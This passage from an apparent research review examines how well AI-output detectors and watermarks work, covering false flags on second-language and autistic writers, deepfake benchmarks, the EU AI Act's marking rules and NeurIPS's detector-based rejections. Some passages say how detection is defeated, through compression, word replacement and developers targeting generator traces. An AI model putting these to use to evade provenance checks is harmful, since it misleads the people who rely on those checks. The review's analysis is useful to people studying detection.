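A modest difference in average scores can produce a large difference in false flags. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for native speakers, 1 for second-language writers and 4 for machine text.

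| Threshold | FPR, native speakers | FPR, second-language writers | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 9% | 95% |
| 3.33 | 0.04% | 1% | 75% |
| 3.54 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 68% |

Raising the threshold reduces wrongful flags in both groups, but the ratio between their rates grows from about 9 to about 28. So a very low average FPR is not evidence that everyone faces the same risk. A wider gap between human and machine scores helps more than a stricter threshold. If machine text averaged 8 instead of 4, a threshold of 4.5 would catch over 99.9% of it and wrongly flag 0.02% of second-language writers.

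Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs the GRE exam for graduate school applicants, trained detectors on 10,000 essays by test-takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT. The detectors combined GPT-2 perplexity with other features of the language. The best one was almost 100% accurate, and the researchers found no evidence that it disadvantaged non-native speakers.

Both results can be right, as Schnell points out, because the experiments differed. Liang and colleagues tested ready-made detectors on writers the developers may never have considered. The ETS researchers built detectors for one exam, using essays by people who take it. Suppose second-language essays have low perplexity but also contain small grammatical mistakes that ChatGPT rarely makes. A classifier that uses both features can learn that the combination points to a person, while a detector that measures only perplexity can't. But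 the ETS result is also limited to the conditions of its experiment, which covered one kind of essay and the ChatGPT of its time.

### Tests of newer detectors

The most informative test of current commercial detectors comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, which covers 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. About half of the applicants came from institutions abroad. Three of the six admissions cycles had deadlines before ChatGPT's release or one day after it, so nearly every flag on those essays should be false. The ranges cover these three cycles.

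| What counts as a flag | FPR per essay | FPR per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" | up to 0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The rates per applicant are higher because each person submitted several essays, and one flagged essay was enough to count the applicant as flagged. An institution that bans all AI help might also act on "mixed" labels. In the worst year, Pangram would then have flagged almost one honest applicant in eight. That rate nearly doubled between 2020 and 2022, before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. Changes in how people write might explain the rise, or some applicants may already have used other writing tools.

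The researchers found no evidence that the false positive rate differed for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But the published rates imply that GPTZero wrongly flagged only about 30 applicants across all three cycles, so one group's rate could have been twice another's without showing up clearly. A gap as large as the one between 61% and 5% would have been obvious, though.

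In 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Most of this gap probably reflects greater use of AI by international applicants rather than bias in the detector. GPTZero flagged about 1% of applicants before ChatGPT, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain a 30-point difference.

The detector company Turnitin similarly reports that its own test found no significant bias against English learners in documents of at least 300 words. It also found that shorter documents produce more false positives. Universities don't always check whether such results apply to their students. According to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), the student ombudsman for England and Wales partly upheld one second-language student's complaint. The ombudsman found, among other things, that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector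 might be less reliable for such students.

Small tests can't establish how often detectors wrongly flag human writing. Do mentions a study that found no false positives among 160 genuine student assignments, but a detector with a false positive rate of nearly 2% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

### Editing as a source of unequal flags

Detectors may also flag second-language writers more often because these writers ask for more help with their English. *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) describes a test on letters to a dermatology journal by authors in the United States and in three Asian countries where English isn't the main language. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human. After a model polished the letters for readability, the detectors marked 75% to 85%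 of them as AI-generated, whatever the authors' language background.

A detector that gives identical texts the same result can still flag one group much more often than another. Suppose it flags 80% of letters polished with a language model and 2% of unpolished ones. If half of second-language writers and a tenth of native speakers polish their letters this way, it will flag 41% of the first group and about 10% of the second. Whether flagging a polished letter is an error depends on whether the rules allow polishing.

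Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, object that an American address is a poor sign of native English, since many researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere. Such misclassification usually makes a real gap look smaller. If the true false positive rates were 5% for second-language writers and 1% for native speakers, and 30% of the "native" group were second-language writers, that group's measured rate would be 2.2%. The admissions study has the same problem, because international applicants may be native speakers.

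Human editing allows a cleaner comparison, because the author and content stay the same. *Style as a Confound* used manuscripts by non-native speakers that native-speaking editors had corrected at the company Wordvice, where one of the paper's three authors works. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the corrections lowered the FPR of the detector MAGE from 17% to 8% but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32%. If detectors simply penalized second-language English, both rates should have fallen.

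Across the 13 open detectors in that study, the false positive rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The extremes reflect the threshold more than the writers. The researchers put every detector's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for all of them, and a detector that flags every human manuscript plainly has the wrong threshold. Binoculars flagged almost no manuscripts, edited or unedited, but the study included no machine text, so it can't show whether Binoculars would have caught any at that setting. It also included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it doesn't measure the gap that Liang and colleagues reported.

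MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026), a news article from November, brought this study to a wider audience. The article is mainly about a review published in *Discover Education* on October 17, which covered 90 studies from 2020 to 2026. According to the article, the review found false positives, problems involving language differences, and large disagreements between detectors. But the article gives no error rates from the review, and detectors changed enormously over those years.

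The article's figures come from other work. One source is evidently *Style as a Confound*, since the article mentions the same 135,389 document pairs and 13 detectors. The other is a February 2026 study that tested two commercial detectors on 192 texts, some of them mixed. Originality.ai was 69% accurate and Turnitin 61%. These are poor results, but overall accuracy doesn't show how many human writers the detectors wrongly flagged, and people disagree about how to label mixed text.

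### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics say people have wrongly accused them of using AI because their writing seems formal or formulaic. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, looked for bias against autistic writing by running an AI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from 13 forums about autism and 1.5% of posts from 12 general forums on similar personal topics.

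Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on about 33,000 longer posts, each cut to 300 words. The detector still flagged 1.7% of the autism-forum posts, compared with 1.2% of the others, a difference of five posts per thousand.

Perplexity doesn't seem to explain the difference. It was slightly higher in the posts from the autism forums, which should have made them look more human to this detector. The groups are also imprecise, because relatives of autistic people post in the autism forums and autistic people post in the general ones. This probably makes any real gap look smaller.

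The larger problem is the detector, which OpenAI released for GPT-2 in 2019. Jabarian and Imas found that it flagged 95% of human passages, and what appears to be the same detector flagged 93% of the unedited manuscripts in *Style as a Confound*. It flagged under 2% of Reddit posts. Genre could explain some of that difference, but the researchers may also have set up the detector or read its output differently. The result is a reason to test current detectors on autistic writers' work, but it is little evidence of how those detectors would do.

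Other groups may be at risk too. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Teachers can make such accusations without a detector, so the survey isn't direct evidence of detector errors.

### Keeping the error rate low for every writer

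Garland argues that some unfairness is unavoidable however good detectors become. The inequality TPR ≤ FPR + TV applies to each writer separately, where FPR is the writer's own risk of a false flag and TV is the distance between their writing and the machine's. The detector's TPR on machine text is the same whoever the innocent writer is. So if a university promises every student a low FPR, the student who writes most like the machine limits how much machine text the detector can catch. In Garland's earlier example, a promised FPR of 1% and a closest student at a TV of 0.05 gave a maximum TPR of 6%.

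A second version of the argument concerns the average. Suppose a share *s* of students write within a distance *d* of the machine. Each of them has an FPR of at least TPR − *d*. Even if the detector never flags anyone else, the average must satisfy

average FPR ≥ s × (TPR − d)

In Garland's example, 10% of students are within 0.05 of the machine, and the detector has a TPR of 80%. The FPR for those students is at least 75%, so the average FPR across all students is at least 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5%. If 10,000 honest students each submit an essay, at least 750 false accusations are expected.

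Garland says that nobody has measured these quantities but considers such values plausible. The evidence is Liang and colleagues' 61.3% and a set of estimates from 2023 that put the total variation distance between human and machine passages at roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Neither supports the example well. A high false positive rate may only mean that the detector is bad, and the distance estimates came from classifiers, so they are only lower bounds.

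Recent measurements allow a better check, because the inequality can also be solved for *s*:

s ≤ average FPR / (TPR − d)

In Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon had a TPR of 97% and an FPR of about 0.01%. Writers within 0.05 of the machine therefore produced at most about one in 9,000 of the human documents. If the true FPR was as high as 0.05%, the limit rises to one in 1,800. If such writers had produced 10% of the documents, the FPR would have been at least 9%. Garland's theorem is correct, but the example is far from the results for these collections of fairly long English documents.

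The argument still matters for rare individuals. At a university with 30,000 students, an average FPR of 0.02% could mean that six students have every essay flagged and no other student is ever flagged. No test has ruled this out, and it would be hard to rule out for any one student, because showing with 95% confidence that their FPR is below 1% would take about 300 of their essays without a false flag.

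Groups are easier to check, since about 3,000 essays with no false flags would show that a group's rate is below 0.1%. Garland also applies the inequality to groups. If a detector catches 97% of machine text and wrongly flags no more than 1% of a group's writing, the total variation distance between that group's pooled writing and the machine's must be at least 0.96. Garland acknowledges that if a classifier can easily separate the two, the theorem no longer predicts harm to that group on average.

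The distance between student and model writing also depends on the assignment. Garland expects it to be smaller for a 500-word summary of an article, where students and models have little freedom, than for an essay about personal experience. A student's risk of being wrongly flagged might therefore differ between assignments in the same course.

### Machine text that detectors miss more often

Detectors' misses are also uneven, and they seem to be more common in scientific writing. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, Pangram missed 45% of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. Epoch AI found the same weakness in three detectors when models imitated an author's style. The February 2026 study that MercoPress describes also had worse results on scientific texts than on humanities texts.

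This can distort comparisons between fields. If 40% of abstracts in both the health and the social sciences were such rewrites, Pangram, given its miss rates, would flag 22% of health abstracts and 29% of social science abstracts. A reader could wrongly conclude that social scientists use AI more. A health scientist who breaks a ban on AI is also less likely to be caught than a social scientist who does.

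Detectors can also work poorly in languages other than English. In Visokay and colleagues' study, the open version of Pangram missed most non-English machine text but wrongly flagged more than a quarter of old bilingual web pages, so a detector that misses a lot of machine text can still flag honest writers. The Kazakh detector's near-perfect ranking suggests that more training could help in some languages.

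Reducing false flags for one group can increase the share of machine text missed in that group. In the example with normally distributed scores, a university could hold the FPR at 1% for everyone by using a threshold of 2.33 for native speakers and 3.33 for second-language writers. It would then miss 5% of the machine essays that native speakers submit and 25% of those that second-language writers submit. With one threshold for everyone, it would miss the same share from both groups but wrongly flag second-language writers more often. Only a detector that better separates both groups' writing from machine text can reduce false flags and misses at the same time.

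## Whether images, sound and video differ from text

The Maryland inequality applies to images, sound and video as well as to text, but the forecast could still differ. A media file holds far more data than a page of prose, which should help a detector. But websites compress and resize much of what people upload, which can destroy the evidence.

### Why a media file might hold more evidence

A text of 500 tokens gives a detector 500 choices to examine, while a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers. The many-samples theorem guarantees error rates below 1% if the total variation distance (TV) is at least about 0.14 for each token in the text, or about 0.0017 for each number in the image. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of having an image to examine, because the theorem assumes independence and neighbouring pixels are usually very alike. Still,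 a detector can find regularities in an image that are much too faint for anyone to see.

Many generators leave such regularities because they first produce a compact version of an image or sound and then expand it. One way to expand a signal is to insert zeros between its samples and smooth over the gaps. The zeros create copies of the signal's frequencies at regular intervals, and smoothing may not remove every copy. For example, if a generator expands audio from 11,025 to 44,100 samples per second, a constant offset in the original signal can leave faint peaks at 11,025 and 22,050 hertz. According to *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026), the positions of such peaks in AI music depend only on the generator's architecture, so better training data wouldn't move them, though a new architecture might.

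An image also has more room for a watermark than a text does. In the green-list test, 200 tokens give a z-score of about 4.2 if 65% of them are green. If a similar mark could use all 3.1 million numbers in the image independently, a green share of 50.2% would give a z-score of about 7.

### Deezer's music detector

The streaming service Deezer used a detector to identify over 42 million fully AI-generated tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, and removed them from recommendations. It receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

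*AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), by researchers at Deezer, describes one way to detect machine-made music. Many music generators end with part of an autoencoder, a network that compresses sound and then rebuilds it. The researchers passed human music through autoencoders and trained a detector to recognize the traces this left. The detector recognized 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a generator whose output it had not been trained on.

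This is a good result, but the snippets came from only 50 tracks. The detector's training also included Encodec, the type of autoencoder that MusicGen uses, so it covered this kind of trace but not MusicGen itself. The test contained no human music, so it gives no false positive rate.

Deezer's October 2026 description of its commercial tool gives no error rate either. On a day with 90,000 human tracks, the tool would mislabel 90 of them if its false positive rate were 0.1%. Wendel writes that the tool detects music from Suno, Udio and Riffusion, and that Deezer could add almost any similar generator if it had examples. The company also reports "significant progress" on generators it has no examples of, but gives no figures. Deezer licenses the tool to others, so it benefits from these claims.

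### Detectors outside their own benchmarks

Deezer can examine the files that suppliers send it, but journalists and fact-checkers usually see a copy that has already circulated. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possible deepfakes (media that AI has fabricated or altered). They tested three openly available detectors for each medium, then retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest.

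| Medium | Average AUROC on earlier benchmarks | Average AUROC on 2024 material | Best accuracy after retraining | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 69% | 82% |

The collection was probably harder to classify than typical media, because people often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves. The audio results may also overstate the accuracy of commercial detectors, since the researchers sometimes used such detectors to help label recordings.

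Image detectors had the same problem with the generators of 2025 and 2026. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors on images from 26 of these generators and an equal number of real images. Accuracy ranged from 39% to 55%, and three detectors caught at most 0.2% of the generated images.

Retraining on 12,660 images from the same collection raised the accuracy of a detector called AIDE from 50% to 87%, and that of a 2020 design from 53% to 85%. The best detector, which Ding and colleagues designed, had a TPR of 87% at an FPR of 10%, so the TV between the real and generated images was at least 0.77. The earlier failures are therefore not evidence that generated images had become like real ones.

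However, some of that distance may be specific to the collection. The same detector was only about 70% and 68% accurate on two other collections, and on one of them it flagged 47% of real images as machine-made.

Newer generators aren't always harder to detect. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the detector B-Free was 98.9% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.3, 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5, and 72.1% on the newer GPT-Image-2.

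*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on circulating material, using 600 generated or edited images and 638 genuine photographs. Ten specialized detectors caught 16% to 38% of the fakes, with false positive rates from 2% to 26%. General models that accept images did better on average. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% with a false positive rate of 1.6%.

Part of that success was closer to fact-checking than to detecting a statistical difference. Kimi K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the basis that the sign had survived the wildfire. Captions and other surrounding material also helped. Cropping the surroundings from 126 images that came inside posts or collages lowered Gemini's TPR from 78% to 60%.

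### Current video and voice generators

Public video detectors do very badly on current generators. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave nine generators the first frames of 1,830 real clips of events such as wars and disasters, and the generators produced 16,056 alternative continuations. At a false positive rate of 5%, where flagging clips at random would catch 5% of the generated ones, seven conventional detectors caught an average of 3% to 8%, depending on the generator.

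Some of these failures still contained information. When one generator worked from a written prompt alone, without a real first frame, the detector CNNSpot had an AUROC of 0.16. Reversing its scores would give 0.84, so by the Maryland bound the TV between those clips and the real ones was at least 0.44. The detector had found a difference but interpreted it the wrong way round. (Part of the difference may have been resolution, which the researchers left as each generator produced it.)

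Another detector, Skyra, apparently relied on the time labels that its prompt normally gives for each frame. On the clips that had fooled five human reviewers, two versions of Skyra had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on real and generated items) of 72% and 74.5%. When frame numbers replaced the times, both fell to 53.7%.

Voice detection looks much better, at least for the best commercial products. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a report by the company that makes the winning detector, describes an independent leaderboard of 28 systems. The company's two models each made three errors on 4,524 files, with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

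The accuracy of older voice detectors varies widely from one generator to the next. *RVCBench* (2026) reports that the equal error rate of the detector AASIST ranged from 0% on one generator to 57% on another. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes and wrongly flags real recordings at the same rate, and guessing would give 50%.

### What people can see and hear

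Human accuracy depends heavily on which items researchers choose. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people averaged 85% accuracy on portraits from two mid-2025 generators. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), which used images chosen to be difficult, 165 people averaged 54%.

The table breaks down the portrait results the same way as *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). The figures for other images come from *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), and those for crisis videos come from Liang and colleagues. The figures for text-to-video clips come from *Synthetic Realities* (2026), which had 87 viewers. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected the 2026 voice judgments from 1,768 people and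 compared them with a similar study from 2021. Someone who only guessed would have a gap of about zero.

| What people judged | Machine items recognized | Real items called machine-made | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 85% | 14% | 70 |
| Images of everyday life | 58% | 20% | 38 |
| Images of special scenarios | 40% | 21% | 19 |
| Crisis videos | 60% | 23% | 38 |
| Text-to-video clips | 43% | 36% | 7 |
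| Voices, 2021 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| Voices, 2026 | 71% | 36% | 35 |

Listeners have become worse at telling fake speech from real speech. The gap between how often they flagged fake speech and how often they flagged real speech fell by 10 points. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have become more suspicious of real speech, not worse at noticing fakes, but greater suspicion alone should also have led them to catch more fakes. The number of voice systems used to make the fakes also rose from 13 to 138. The accuracy of the researchers' own software detector barely changed, from 95.5% in 2021 to 94.5% in 2026.

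Deezer's best-known figure about listeners is harder to interpret. In a November 2025 survey, 9,000 people heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% couldn't tell which were which. If success meant judging all three songs correctly, guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, so a 3% success rate would be worse than chance. Many listeners probably shared a wrong impression of at least one song, rather than hearing no difference between AI and human music. People also seem to overestimate how well they avoid AI music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's data showed that 57% of people had some.

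### How this compares with text

So far, the extra data in a media file hasn't made images or video easier to classify than text. Gemini 4 Carbon did far better on fully machine-written documents than the best image detector did in *AIGI-26*. The comparison is uneven because the image detector is a tiny academic network and Gemini is one of the strongest models available. The best voice detector came much closer to the text results. More data helps only when a detector has learned which regularities to look for.

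Pictures and videos can lose evidence of their origin when someone merely shares them, because uploading a picture can change nearly every pixel. Copying a paragraph leaves every word unchanged, so text loses such evidence mostly when someone rewrites it. Liang and colleagues simulated sharing by compressing clips, halving their resolution, reducing them to 8 frames a second and adding a news badge. The average true positive rate of five detector configurations based on multimodal models fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) similarly cites a benchmark in which simple changes to quality defeated most open-source detectors.

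Developers are trying to fix this by training detectors on damaged files. In *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) ranked competitors mainly by AUROC on images that had gone through one to five random distortions. This training can teach a detector to use whatever evidence remains, but it can't restore evidence that compression has removed.

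Unfamiliar generators cause problems for detectors in every medium, but image and video detectors have done worse than text detectors. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, text detectors trained only on a company's earlier models still caught more than 85% of the output from each of 18 of the 20 new versions. Most of the image detectors in *AIGI-26* performed near chance before retraining, though their task was harder because many had been trained on generators several years older than those in the test.

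These results suggest a way to argue that detection must fail without assuming that generators will improve. Putting real and generated files through the same process can't increase the total variation distance between them, and may lower it a lot. In an extreme case, a site that shrank every picture to a single pixel would leave almost nothing to detect. Detection could therefore fail on the copies that circulate even if the original files stay easy to classify.

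The opposing view, that detection can last, is most convincing where someone checks original files, as Deezer does. Developers also have little commercial reason to remove traces that customers can't see or hear, whereas they do have reason to change a chatbot's style, since it can annoy users. But a developer who wanted to evade detectors could target those traces, and changing a model's architecture could remove them by accident.

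The case for marking output at the source is stronger for images, sound and video than for text. Today's detectors often fail on circulating copies, and a developer can design a watermark to survive ordinary compression, while nothing ensures that an accidental trace will survive it. But marking still leaves a gap in coverage for open models, which made up 16 of the 26 generators in *AIGI-26* and four of the nine that Liang and colleagues used for video.

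## Rules and institutions that depend on identifying machine output

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI in the European Union to mark its output. California and China also rely largely on marks. Conferences, journals and universities usually receive text without a mark they can check, so they use detectors or ask writers to disclose how they used AI.

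### Two duties in the AI Act

Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for its cost and the state of the art. The duty doesn't cover systems that only assist with standard editing or that leave the user's material substantially unchanged.

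Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people and organizations that use a system, to disclose deepfakes, as well as machine-made text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has had human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that the two duties can produce odd results together. A newspaper doesn't have to label an article written entirely by a model if an editor reviewed it and the paper takes responsibility for it. But Claude's watermark can end up in an email that the model only proofread, although the Act exempts such help from marking.

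The duties also need different evidence. To check compliance with Article 50(2), an authority can generate a thousand texts with a chatbot and test them for marks with the company's own detector, so it doesn't have to identify text of unknown origin. To enforce Article 50(4) against a publisher, it would have to show that a model produced an unlabeled text and that nobody reviewed it. A watermark might help show that a model produced the text, but only the publisher's records could show whether anyone reviewed it, so Article 50(4) relies on honest disclosure.

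Both duties applied from August 2, 2026, but a late amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply with Article 50(2). According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the maximum fine for failing to mark output is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

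### What counts as good enough marking

The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published the final version on June 10. Signing is voluntary. For companies that sign, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code, according to the Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the law.

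Signatories must normally mark output with at least signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique currently passes all four legal tests. This requirement covers images, sound, video and text inside files such as PDFs. Free-form text, such as a chat reply, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) doesn't need a watermark either.

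A machine-written social media post can therefore comply with the Code without carrying a mark. Short posts can also be very hard for post-hoc detectors to classify.

The Code gives each of the four legal tests a more practical meaning:

| Test | What signatories have to achieve |
|---|---|
| Effective | People can get a detection result and understand it |
| Reliable | Error rates are low on unaltered content of different lengths and kinds |
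| Robust | Detection still works after ordinary processing, and resists deliberate removal or forgery |
| Interoperable | Detection works across different companies' systems |

None of these has a numerical pass mark. Until recognized benchmarks exist, companies test their systems against their own, and the authorities can review the results. In OpenAI's own tests, textGrain missed about a fifth of 200-token passages, and nothing in the Code determines whether that is good enough.

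Robustness is the hardest test for text watermarks. The Code's examples of ordinary processing include replacing words, paraphrasing and translating a text back and forth. Replacing words can be enough to defeat a text watermark, as textGrain's results showed, so a company can comply only because the law limits the duty to what is technically feasible. The Code assesses layers of marking together, so good metadata can make up for a weak watermark in other media, but free-form text has no second layer.

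A company may also log its model's output and search the log for matches, much like the retrieval method that Krishna and colleagues proposed. Logging is optional under the Code and can't replace the required marks. The Code also limits what a company may store and for how long.

### Who can check a text

In July, the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines stating that marking is meant to let people tell AI content from other content and verify its origin. These people include everyone likely to be exposed to the content. Signatories must therefore offer free detection tools, and the public must have access to them if it may see the content.

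The Code makes an exception for watermarks in free-form text. Because these are less reliable, a company may limit detection to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organizations. The restriction is supposed to end once better methods become standard. Until then, an ordinary reader who suspects that a machine wrote an article may have no way to check.

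Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that Scott Aaronson, who proposed one of the first text watermarks, was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public lacks effective detection tools. The article appeared on December 2, the day the transition period ended.

Even someone with access to every detector would have trouble using them all. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that each run the same open model and mark its output with their own key. A reader would have to run a hundred tests on a post, and false positives would add up across them. To keep the combined false positive rate at 1%, each test would need a rate of about 0.01%, so it would probably miss more marked text.

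Signatories have until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can provide a standard way to send queries to the right detector, run a shared detector, mark the content with a public "signpost" that identifies which detector to use, or use another method that works comparably well. A shared detector saves the reader effort, but if it runs every company's test, it has the same problem with false positives. A signpost avoids most of those tests, though a mark that anyone can read may be easier to remove or forge.

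### Why post-hoc detection is optional

The Code calls post-hoc detection "forensic detection." A company may offer it as a way to recognize its own output after someone has removed the marks. It is optional because, in June 2026, the drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

This judgment fits the evidence well for images and video, where public detectors did badly on new generators and on files that had circulated online. For text, it looks too pessimistic about long, unedited documents, but the law's tests also cover altered text and content of varied length. A company's detector would also have to recognize that company's output, not just machine text in general. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 could reliably recognize text from the three largest American developers but usually not from others.

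### Who has signed

By November 18, 103 organizations had signed the part of the Code for providers and 219 the part for deployers, according to the European Commission (2026). Some signed both, so the total was 266. The providers that signed include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI or the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The law still applies to their systems in the EU, but they have to show compliance another way.

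Signatories differ in how widely they apply watermarks. Claude's watermark applies worldwide, while ChatGPT's applies only in the EU. OpenAI also leaves it to developers who build on its models to turn the watermark on (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). A developer who sells a writing app in the EU is a provider under the Act, so the developer would be responsible if the watermark were left off.

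Open models remain the largest gap. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from other duties but not from Article 50, so a company that offers an open model as a chatbot must mark the output. However, the Code only encourages the developers of open models to build in a watermark.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated content, let users add a visible one, and offer a free public detection tool. The legislature passed the law in 2024 and later moved its starting date to August 2, 2026, the same day as the EU's rules. Starting in 2027, an amendment requires large online platforms to show users the provenance data in files.

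Leaving out text makes the law much easier to comply with, because it avoids the weakest kind of watermark and any need to restrict the detection tool to experts. But the law therefore does not cover machine-written essays, reviews or news.

China's labeling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, cover text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes. Providers must add visible labels in many cases, along with hidden labels in file metadata. Text copied out of a file loses the hidden label. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

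The measures make more use of platforms than the European rules do. A platform has to check the files that users upload and tell readers how strong the evidence is:

| What the platform finds | What it tells readers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user says AI made it | It may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated |

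China combines marks, disclosure and post-hoc detection. The graded labels make errors less harmful, since a person whose real photograph is labeled "suspected" loses much less than a student who fails a course because of a detection error. But the errors can still add up. At a false positive rate of 1%, a platform that checked a million human posts a day would wrongly label 10,000 of them "suspected".

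### The 178 papers that NeurIPS rejected

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, used post-hoc detection to reject papers in the same month that the European experts judged it too immature to require. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors to write the text substantially themselves (NeurIPS, 2026). They could use AI for copy-editing and similar minor changes, and had to declare how they used it.

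The organizers ran the submissions through Pangram 3.3.2, which divides a paper into passages and classifies each one separately. With its usual passages of 250 to 350 words, it flagged every passage in 28.2% of the papers. A flagged passage can still contain some human writing, so the organizers switched to passages of about 100 words. The share of papers with at least 90% of their passages flagged then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

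The stricter method also missed more. The organizers tested it on ten papers by ChatGPT, and only seven had at least 90% of their passages flagged, compared with all ten under the usual method. They accepted this in order to reduce false accusations, and combined the detector's score with other evidence:

| Passages flagged | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
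| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for proof | 123 |

The 178 rejected papers were 18.4% of all submissions, and their authors had no ordinary right of appeal. The other 123 groups of authors had until June 15 to supply a version history that included a draft from before they used AI. They also had to show that the model's edits added no new substance.

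It is uncertain how many of the 178 rejections were mistakes. As a control, NeurIPS ran Pangram with its usual passages on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT's release. No paper had half or more of its passages flagged. That result alone is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.9%, which would mean about 18 wrongly flagged papers if all 969 submissions were honest. The organizers also cite audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean at most about one.

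Papers edited by a model are a bigger worry than random errors. The organizers had GPT 5.5 proofread and copy-edit ten human passages, and Pangram flagged none of them, though with so small a sample the true rate could still be as high as 26%. The slightly older Pangram 3.2 flagged most of the polished abstracts in Karr and colleagues' study. The two results don't contradict each other, because the Pangram version, the editing model and the instructions all differed. But an author who had a model polish every paragraph, believing this was allowed copy-editing, could have most of the paper flagged.

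The organizers knew that they couldn't always distinguish responsible use of AI from forbidden use, and decided that authors who use it heavily should bear the burden of proof. A conference can defend this more easily than a university can, because a rejected author can usually submit the paper elsewhere. It can also tolerate failing to catch some forbidden use, since reviewers still read every paper that gets through. Using other evidence helps too, although rejecting a paper partly because a co-author had another paper rejected may punish someone who did nothing wrong.

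### Conferences and journals that rely on disclosure

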